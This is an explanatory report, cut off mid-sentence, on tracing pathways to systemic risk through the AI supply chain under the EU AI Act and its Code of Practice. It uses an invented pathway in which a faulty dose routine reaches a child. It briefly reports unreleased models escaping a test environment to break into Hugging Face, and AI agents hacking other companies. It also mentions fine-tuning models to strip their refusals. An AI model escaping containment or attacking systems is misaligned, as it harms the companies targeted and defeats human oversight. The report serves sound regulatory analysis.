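# Continuous analysis of pathways to systemic risk across the AI supply chain

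## What a pathway to systemic risk is, and what the AI supply chain contains

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their products. Since many products may run on one model, a fault or a dangerous ability in that model can hurt people who have never dealt with the company that trained it. Pathway analysis means working out, step by step, where such a harm could start, which organisations it could pass through and whom it could reach. The phrase entered European AI policy in November 2024, when the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI called for developers to carry out a "continuous and thorough analysis of the pathways to systemic risks". Most of the words in that phrase have a technical meaning, and "systemic risk" has two technical meanings.

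### Systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk in Article 3, point 65. The definition has three elements.

First, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A harm that less advanced models could cause just as easily does not count. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Act also uses a numerical proxy, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

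Second, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The reach criterion doesn't mention harm, but the same article defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a hugely popular model with no plausible way of hurting anyone would not pose a systemic risk.

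Third, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the EU's term for the supply chain. *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks, even though a terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon uses only one link of the chain. That case fits the third element only if we read it broadly, so that it covers a capability that spreads with the model. Under the same recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise at any point in the model's life, and depends on factors such as its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

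Bankers and financial supervisors used the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act did. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes Kaufman and Scott, two scholars of financial regulation, who define it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than individual parts of it, with most of the parts moving together. The failure starts inside the system and spreads through its internal links, as in the 2008 financial crisis. Carey points out that the AI Act's definition also covers harms that arise from the interaction between models and society, such as the erosion of democratic processes.

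The two senses don't always cover the same events. Suppose a model provider's servers fail for a day and ten banks lose their customer service at once. A financial supervisor would call that systemic. It is doubtful that the AI Act would, because a much weaker model would have failed in the same way. On the other hand, the list in Recital 110 ends with the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity. Carey objects that the concept stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that companies end up deciding much of its content. This objection seems right, at least for borderline cases.

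### The supply chain, stage by stage

Nobody has a complete map of the AI supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) made one of the largest attempts in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 model developers, gathered over 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract the business relationships in them. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The network they describe has loops, where a firm can be both a supplier and a customer of another. "Upstream" means nearer the inputs and "downstream" nearer the users. The stages that follow are in a simplified order, and large companies occupy several of them.

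Some training data comes from specialist suppliers such as Scale AI, and much of it comes from scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. A programmer who posts code on a public site may become a supplier without knowing it, and does not see how the code is used. The developer holds the data but cannot read it all. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists the resulting problems: large scrapes are open to deliberate poisoning, and strict filtering removes good data along with the bad. Documentation may be lost when data passes between organisations, so the recipient does not learn the data's limitations.

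Training also needs computing power. Nvidia designs chips, TSMC manufactures them, and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines. A cloud company knows how much capacity a customer uses, but often knows little about what the customer is training. Computing and hardware is the most concentrated part of the network. Using a standard index of concentration, Cen and colleagues find that its 740 companies are about as concentrated as 18 equal firms would be, while the 1,204 companies in models are about as concentrated as 28 equal firms. The index is only a rough guide to market power because it is based on publicly reported relationships and doesn't account for revenue.

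The software used to build AI models gets less attention. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites an analysis that found Caffe, a toolkit for building AI models, relied on more than 130 other software libraries. Researchers have also shown that a flaw in one common mathematical library could crash applications built on TensorFlow, another such toolkit. The volunteers who maintain a library like that usually have no list of the models that depend on it.

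The provider, the organisation that trains the model, knows the model better than anyone else. It chooses the design, the data and the built-in safeguards. Teichmann (2026) observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the provider can also foresee general dangers, such as disinformation or help with malware. However, the provider mostly cannot see the setting in which somebody will eventually use the model.

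Before release, staff test the model and may use it inside the company. Outsiders see almost none of this, but harm can still start at this stage. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts in EU law as placing a model on the market when the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

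Providers release models in two main ways, and the choice largely determines what they can see afterwards. With an API (an interface through which customers send queries to the provider's own servers), the provider can watch how customers use the model, forbid some uses and change the model centrally. Brown notes that the customer may lack the expertise to monitor the model. Providers can instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Users can then inspect and alter the model freely, but the provider can no longer track it.

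Many firms modify a model before using it. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a commercial arrangement in which the provider supplies the model and the computing, and the customer supplies data and expertise. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes other operations, including averaging the weights of several models and training a new model on an old one's outputs. The firm modifying a model knows what it added but knows little about the effects of earlier training.

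Under EU law, those who modify a general-purpose AI model take on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold, so most modifiers have few duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computing is a poor measure of such changes because a small, well-targeted modification may change a model's behaviour a lot.

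A downstream provider, the firm that builds a product on a model, knows what the product is for and receives documents from upstream about the model's intended tasks, technical format and types of training data, but it does not see the training itself. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an update to the underlying model can bring new errors into the product without the firm's knowledge, and that the firm may be unable to reverse the update. They also find no standard mechanism for auditing or tracing a fault across several companies.

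Users are at the far end of the supply chain. One example is a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool on patients, who may not know that AI is involved. The hospital is likely to be the first to notice a harm and to know the least about its cause. If the AI Act classes the tool as high-risk, the hospital must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which can help an investigator trace a harm back to its cause. Brown reports a proposal from Stanford researchers that users should file fault reports with the developer, as they do for ordinary software, and that developers should notify everyone downstream when they release an update. Notifying everyone is hard for downloaded models, because no one knows everyone who uses them.

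### The parts of a pathway

A pathway is a sequence of causal steps from a source of risk to a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses terms from general risk management. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. An event is an occurrence or a change of circumstances, and a consequence is the outcome of an event. In Chin's weapons example, the source is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a chemical or biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

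The pathway below is invented. It follows a flaw in public code until it reaches a patient.

| Step | What happens | Part of the pathway | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A routine for calculating drug doses circulates in public code. If the patient's weight is missing, it assumes 70 kg instead of stopping. | Source | Programmers who copy it |
| 2 | A model developer scrapes the code. The filters let it through, because it runs without errors. | Link | The developer, if it searches for this flaw |
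| 3 | The model learns to suggest the same routine. | Link | The developer, if it tests medical code |
| 4 | Another company builds a coding assistant on the model. | Link | That company, in its own tests |
| 5 | A programmer at a hospital-software firm accepts the suggestion, and hospitals install the program. | Link | A colleague who reviews the code |
| 6 | A small child arrives with no recorded weight. The screen shows an adult dose and a nurse gives it. | Event | The nurse or a pharmacist |
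| 7 | The child suffers an overdose. | Consequence | The hospital |

No one in the last column can see the whole route. The labels are partly a matter of choice, as Chin concedes about separating hazards from other risk sources. An analyst at the model developer might call step 3 the source, since the developer can act on it. The missing weight and the lack of a second check on the ward are also risk sources, because the bad code does not injure the child by itself.

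A single overdose is not a systemic risk. But if the assistant gave the same routine to every firm that writes hospital software, the flaw would spread at scale and so meet the third element of the legal definition. The first element is harder to satisfy, because a weak autocomplete tool could copy bad code just as easily. The best argument that the flaw satisfies it is that programmers accept whole programs without reading them only when they trust the model's ability.

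### Chains, branches, loops and slow accumulation

The table shows a chain in which each step leads to only one other. If several software firms use the assistant, the pathway branches at step 5, and hospitals that bought different products as a precaution share the same flaw. Hopkins and colleagues call the general problem homogenisation, meaning that a weakness in one model or dataset can spread through everything built on it.

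If one of those firms publishes code containing the faulty routine, the next scrape collects it, and the next model's training data contains more copies of the routine than the last model's did. This creates a loop, which has no clear upstream or downstream. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a fraudster's voice clone that contacts a bank more often than the real customer does, until the bank's system identifies the clone as the customer. Tracing a fault backwards may fail even without a loop, since different inputs can lead to the same output. For example, a hospital that found the 70 kg assumption in its software could not tell from the code alone whether a model had suggested it or a programmer had copied it.

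Some harms build up without any single event causing them. For example, programmers might read a little less of the generated code each year, and hospitals might slowly lose the staff who could work without the software. Each change is harmless on its own, and row 6 of the table would be blank. Chin lists the gradual loss of human control over AI among six catastrophic risks for a similar reason, and separately discusses second-order effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment.

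The shape of a pathway affects the choice of method. Chin recommends traditional risk techniques for linear pathways. A diagram of individual steps, like those nuclear engineers draw, suits linear pathways best. For other pathways, Chin points to methods that examine a system's controls and interactions as a whole, because a complex, tightly linked system can fail even when every part works as intended.

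### The model and its surroundings

An analyst can test a model in isolation. For the invented pathway, that would mean asking it for a thousand dose calculators and counting how many assume 70 kg. This test covers step 3, but it doesn't show whether the coding assistant runs safety checks, whether anyone reviews the code, or how many hospitals buy from the same firm. Those are facts about products and society, and they can change while the model stays the same.

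The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes AI models from the AI systems that companies build from them. Carey argues that a product through which a systemic risk reaches people may escape close oversight, because the duties on systemic risk attach to models, and a system is closely overseen only if it belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories. But if analysis covered only products, ten hospitals would each find and fix one bug, and perhaps none would learn that the ten bugs had a common origin.

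### Three meanings of "continuous"

A model and its uses can change after release. The legal duties begin with the first training run and extend to modifications made once the model is on the market, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. An analysis can account for these changes in three ways.

The simplest way to keep the analysis up to date is to repeat it at fixed intervals. Cen and colleagues update their map this way, using automated searches divided into one-month periods. A change that happens just after one review isn't picked up until the next. Repetition also doesn't fix gaps in the method. Every run of their search misses private deals, pages behind paywalls and most sources in languages other than English. About 80 per cent of the links in the filtered data, counted month by month, are supported by only one document, so missing a single page can mean missing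 a link.

A second way is to fix trigger points in advance, such as a new tool or a large increase in computing, and to redo the analysis when one occurs. Organisations can combine triggers with scheduled reviews. The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* includes both regular reviews of threats and further work when a new setting brings new security risks. Triggers fail when nobody listed the change that matters, or when the person holding the list cannot see it happen. For example, a provider that has published its model's weights will often not know that someone else has fine-tuned them. Changes that accumulate slowly may never set off a trigger.

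The third way is constant monitoring through logs, usage data and incident reports. It detects changes fastest, but only in what somebody has arranged to record. A downloaded model does not necessarily send anything back to its developer. Logs can also contain personal data, and Teichmann notes that storing them raises legal questions. In the invented case, the hospital might well record the overdose as the nurse's mistake, and the model's developer would find nothing. Even with perfect records, monitoring would detect the problem only after a child was injured, unless someone had already thought of the pathway and started counting dose calculators at step 3.

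## The European Union's rules for tracing and updating pathways

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, including its sources, during development, release and use. The article gives no method for doing so. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write one as part of a code of practice. They worked from October 2024 to July 2025 and took comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

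### From the first draft to the final Code

The phrase about pathways comes from Measure 9 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The measure had four parts. Providers would identify the pathways by which developing and deploying their model could produce each systemic risk, and the probability of the risk materialising through them. They would list the capabilities, propensities and other sources that could enable the pathways, and give an indicator for each. They would sort these sources into tiers of severity, including at least one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Finally, they would estimate when they would develop a model that triggered the indicators.

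In the invented case of the dose calculator that assumes a patient weighs 70 kg, a provider following Measure 9 would have described the route from scraped code to the hospital ward and estimated how likely it was to end in an overdose. As an indicator, the provider might have counted how many of a thousand generated dose calculators made that assumption. It would have chosen a count above which it would not tolerate the risk without a safeguard, and estimated when one of its models might reach that count.

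The drafters were unsure about the tiers. They asked readers whether a standard was emerging and whether "severity" was the right word, since risk already combines severity with probability.

The final version is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025 (the Code). It includes versions of all four parts of Measure 9, but they are spread across several commitments and most are less strict.

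| First draft | Final Code | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that find the pathways and the probability of harm through them | Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) and risk estimation (Measure 3.4) | Providers estimate each risk as a whole, and may use words instead of numbers |
| An indicator for each risk source | Analysis of risk sources (Measure 2.1) and measurable tiers (Measure 4.1) | Sources no longer need their own indicators |
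| Tiers of severity, at least one of them intolerable without safeguards | Tiers based on the model's capabilities (Measure 4.1) | At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached |
| Forecast of when a model will trigger the indicators | Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far (Measure 1.1) | Providers may give ranges or probability distributions, and must explain their assumptions |

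The word "pathways" now appears only in the glossary, which defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Signatories commit to modelling every systemic risk they identify, so they still have to trace pathways.

Providers have a weaker duty to estimate probabilities. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can express the result as a score such as "moderate", as a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or as a range of percentages set against a range of losses in euros. Two providers could both report a "moderate" risk even if one thought the harm a hundred times less likely than the other did. A verbal score is also hard to keep up to date, because "moderate" probably would not change if a new tool doubled the chance of one step in a pathway, whereas a percentage would. However, nobody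 has good data for many of these steps, and forcing companies to invent percentages would not have helped much.

The final text also covers the shape of pathways in less detail than the first draft. In that draft, the drafters sorted risks by course of events (linear, recursive, compound or cascading) and by speed (gradual or sudden), and listed feedback loops in the use of data and models as a source of risk. The final lists include compounding and cascading risks and "high velocity", but not loops or gradual harm. The list of sources is open-ended, so a provider may still analyse a flaw that passes from one model's output into the next model's training data, but the text does not prompt it to do so.

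### Identifying, analysing and accepting a risk

A provider must complete the full procedure at least once before it places a model on the market. Under Commitment 2, it first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It decides which are systemic by looking at each risk's nature and possible sources. The suggested sources, listed in an appendix, are 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances or features of the context.

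Four "specified" risks go on every provider's list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider then writes risk scenarios for each risk on the list. Their number and level of detail depend on what is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

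Commitment 3 covers the analysis, which has five elements. Suppose a provider has written a scenario in which criminals with modest skills use its model to attack a water utility.

1. It gathers model-independent information, such as records of past attacks, interviews with security experts and forecasts of how cheap computing will become.
2. It evaluates the model. It might set hacking tasks or run a human uplift study, which compares what people achieve with the model and without it. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody expected.
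3. It models the risk by working out the steps from a criminal's first request to the loss of clean water.
4. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
5. It monitors the model after release and feeds what it learns back into the other four.

The elements may overlap, and a provider may have to repeat them several times. The scenarios matter most in the second element, testing the model. Testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the scenario, and must give it the tools that real users are likely to give it. A provider whose scenarios include only amateur attackers can therefore satisfy this rule with testers of amateur skill. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed or the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests at least 20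 business days for most evaluations.

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must define measurable tiers in advance for each of the four specified risks. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed something, or users get round the safeguards. The drafters did not set a size for the margin. If the risks are not acceptable, the provider has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and go through the procedure again.

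Tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include risk estimates. This weakens the link between pathway analysis and the final decision. If hospitals stopped having a second person check doses, the pathway to an overdose would become more dangerous, but the model would stay in the same tier. The provider must consider its whole analysis when it decides, but a capability threshold is much easier to check than a judgement about hospitals, so a company in a hurry will probably give the threshold more weight.

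Under Commitment 7, the provider sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. In it, the provider justifies its decision, gives the results of its risk modelling and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider also names the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This helps keep the analysis current, because the provider has to commit to some warning signs before it knows whether they will appear.

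### When a provider must look again

Signatories have to combine fixed intervals, trigger points and constant monitoring.

Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, affordances, or the compute the model uses to answer. Each provider describes and justifies its choice in its Safety and Security Framework, its standing document on how it manages risk. If a light test, an incident or post-market monitoring reveals a cause for concern, the provider widens the assessment or repeats the full procedure.

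The provider must also assess the Framework every 12 months, starting from the day it places the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate, that the provider has failed to follow it, or that either will happen. The assessment covers whether the provider has followed the Framework so far and whether its procedures suit the way it expects to develop and release models over the next 12 months.

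Model Reports follow a different rule. A provider must update one when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider named in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use.
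- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because they cast doubt on the tests or because much better tests now exist.

An update normally has to follow within "a reasonable amount of time". But if a provider deliberately changes a model and offers the changed version on the market, it must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For example, a provider that wants to let its chatbot operate a web browser must study the consequences before it releases the feature, at least if the change is material. Once the provider has approved an updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. It can take up to 15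 more business days if it supplies an interim report immediately and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk identified. To rely on the last exception, the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, find that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

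The first exception leaves a gap. Suppose a model stays the same for six months while a hundred hospitals install software written with its help. The third ground in the list covers this change, but a provider can act on it only if it learns of the installations. The six-monthly update would have been a good way to catch changes nobody had noticed, but the provider may be able to skip it because the model hasn't changed. A strict AI Office could answer that the number of users counts as an affordance, since the Code's appendix puts both under the same heading, but the wording doesn't settle the point.

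### How far along the supply chain the Code reaches

At the upstream end, the Code has little on training data. It suggests eight ways of gathering information, including reviewing the data for signs of poisoning or tampering, but a provider can choose others. A separate security measure calls for checking training data for signs of tampering, or for an alternative that protects against sabotage equally well. Neither would catch the faulty dose routine, because the programmer who wrote it made an honest mistake. The Code's list of risk sources omits flaws in the open-source libraries that developers use to build models.

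The rules require closer monitoring of the provider's own products. If a company sells a chatbot or coding assistant that runs on its own model, its post-market monitoring must include how the model behaves inside that product.

For other companies' products, the Code only lists methods a provider could use: collecting feedback, opening a channel for anonymous reports, watching public code repositories and forums for patterns of use, or analysing logs in a way that protects privacy. The provider must document how its model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The same limit applies when testers match their set-up to the products that use similar models. In the preamble, signatories recognise that they should cooperate with licensees and downstream providers and may need agreements to share information, but no commitment obliges them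 to sign one, and most downstream firms haven't signed the Code.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, since a model provider can't inspect a customer's private software or track weights it has published. But the wording also gives providers a reason not to survey their business customers, because a provider that does will have more to document, and more grounds for updating its report, than a competitor that knows nothing about its customers.

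The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical tools, should cover part of what the Code leaves out. However, the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). National authorities, which will do much of this work, are also behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

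Most companies that modify someone else's model fall outside the rules, because few use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the Act's threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the full systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. For other general-purpose models, the duties cover only the modification. Recital 109 of the Act gives the example of adding a description of the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation.

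If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 to cross the line, which is twice the threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Code deals with people who do this indirectly, through the original provider. It lists the ease with which outsiders can remove a model's guardrails as a source of risk, and it requires safeguards that are robust enough against fine-tuning attacks for the way the provider releases the model. A provider that intends to publish weights therefore has to work out beforehand what others might do with them. The duty seems to belong with the original provider, which can still decide not to publish. However, the analysis of that branch is mostly prediction, because there may be nothing to monitor after release.

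### Enforcement since August 2026

The companies that have signed the code of practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed any of the code, but the Act's obligations still apply to it.

Signatories meet the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. They discussed forecasts in March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how data on the use of a model after release can be used in risk assessment. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies might use to justify going ahead with a more capable model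 because a competitor has already released something unsafe. The AI Office insisted that such clauses apply only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. A broad clause would undo much of Commitment 4, because a company could change the level of risk it accepts whenever a competitor released something unsafe.

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission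 could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler found that the Office's approach had been very cooperative before August but had become more demanding. The Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. It has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A downstream firm can use its channel to report that a model provider has broken the rules. Such reports could bring some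 knowledge back up the supply chain, although a firm that merely notices odd behaviour in a model may not consider it an infringement.

The AI Act soon faced its first serious test. In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents running on their models had hacked other companies. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

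The AI Office has a small staff for all this work. At the end of July it had 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to the Commission official who spoke to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone and 200 for carrying out the Act as a whole. They also said that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for its work. Since then the office has gained a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 outside experts. Part-time advisers can help with difficult questions, but they can't read every Model Report, and the AI Office must be able to spot a pathway missing from a report that a large company has had months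 to prepare.

### Is systemic risk a definite category?

Carey's criticism that the AI Act makes uncertainty into a flexible legal category is based partly on how the Act classifies models. They either pose systemic risk or don't, with no grades in between, and lawmakers can revise the standard only by looking back at existing models. As an example of law based on unsettled science, Carey cites EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to spare small fish. Scientists later questioned the policy because removing the largest fish also removed the genetic stock most likely to produce large offspring.

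Carey criticises the influence of the companies that helped to shape the code of practice and also carry out the assessments. Carey expects these companies to favour risks that engineers can measure over harder questions about rights and democracy.

Defenders of the Code can answer some of this criticism. Carey was writing about the third draft, which had moved fundamental rights to a list of other risks for possible consideration. The final version requires every signatory to consider them as one of the five types. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) points out that companies must define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't quietly raise their tolerance just before a release. It also found that, before the Code, hardly any leading developers had defined the level of risk they would accept.

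These replies have limits. A company still chooses its own tiers, and it can revise its Framework as long as it records how and why. Signatories must use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art", meaning ahead of best practice. The European Commission's glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so the companies' own practices set the baseline. CSET also criticises how little the public will see. Providers have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

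The vagueness has also persisted. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study on how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. If Commitment 8 needs such a study, the rule about risk modelling, which is only a few lines long, could use one too.

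Carey is right about where the discretion lies, but a more definite law may not have worked better. A legislature that had fixed a detailed list of pathways in 2024 would probably have missed some that matter now. Carey accepts that rigid rules fail too, and that extra duties for downstream firms could overburden small companies and split the analysis among them. The EU can reduce the discretion over time, as the AI Office reads reports from several companies and tells them which methods are not good enough.

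### Four specified risks, and everything else

The first draft had six risks on its main list. Two of them, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, are no longer listed separately. Automated research is now partly covered by loss of control, which includes models that create or improve other models. Discrimination is now one of many examples in an appendix, along with major accidents, privacy, public mental health, economic security, environmental damage, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent.

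A provider has to write scenarios, model pathways and define tiers for a risk on that longer list only if it first decides that the risk meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. If it concludes that discrimination by its model fails any element of the definition, for example, it doesn't have to take these steps for discrimination.

CSET rightly emphasises that providers have to look beyond the four specified risks, and beyond capabilities to things like a model's tendency to make up facts. The provider must describe its search in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge a provider that reports finding no other risks. But a provider can skip harm to mental health by writing a plausible paragraph, which it can't do for a specified risk such as cyber attacks. With so few staff, the AI Office is likely to begin with the four. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group,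 told Soares that the AI Office could start with cyber risks, and warned it not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because no visible disaster had occurred. All three are specified risks.

There is a good argument for the choice of four risks. They are severe, they clearly depend on advanced capabilities, and companies have at least some experience of testing for them. A provider that had to model thirty risks might model all of them badly. The drawback is that harms that build up slowly through many products get less attention. These harms are hard to trace to one model's capabilities, and nobody is required to start by assuming that they matter.

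### The 10^25 threshold

Alongside the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code published a warning about the 10^25 threshold, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. They had written the chapter for the about 5 to 15 providers at the frontier. A handful of models exceeded the threshold when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore criteria other than computing, and state openly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

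Supervision would get thinner if the number of providers grew. A safety team of 38 people would have two or three officials for each of 15 providers, but with 100 providers, each official would have to supervise two or three. The drafters said in the first draft that they might need a system of tiers if the numbers rose, so that the heaviest duties applied only to the riskiest models. The final Code includes some relief for small companies and for models no riskier than earlier ones, but no such tiers.

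Carey instead argues that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk. A model below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations could be dangerous if somebody built it into critical infrastructure, and a model above it might pose no systemic risk. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which may not count towards its training total. Carey counted about 25 models above the threshold in 2025.

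The Act lets the Commission change the threshold or designate models that fall below it. When designating such a model, the Commission can consider criteria such as the number of parameters, the model's autonomy and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In October 2025, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published a set of studies on such criteria, including one on reach.

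For tracing pathways, reach is more informative than the amount of computing used, because it gives some indication of how many products would inherit a flaw. However, a provider can count its business users only after it releases a model, when the flaw may already be in their products, while it already knows before release how much computing it has used.

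## Mapping pathways with methods from nuclear safety

The Code requires providers to model every systemic risk they identify but doesn't specify how to find the pathways. Nuclear engineers have long had a similar problem, since they must judge how likely a reactor is to melt down without waiting for meltdowns to happen. They use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break a possible disaster into smaller events, estimate how likely each event is and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a version for general-purpose AI.

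### Why a reactor is easier to assess than a model

Engineers use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as a core without cooling water, and works back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If both pumps draw power from the same cable, they may fail together far more often.

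Engineers can do this calculation because they have drawings of the plant and long records of how often pumps fail, but a general-purpose model has neither. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, nobody can break a neural network into components with known failure rates. Its behaviour comes from training, and fine-tuning or a new release can change it. People use it for purposes its developer never planned, and the harm may spread through society. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. The comparison fits a service that the provider keeps updating, but it exaggerates the problem for a downloaded model that nobody alters.

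### Listing what a system can do

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors work through a list of a system's "aspects" in four categories:

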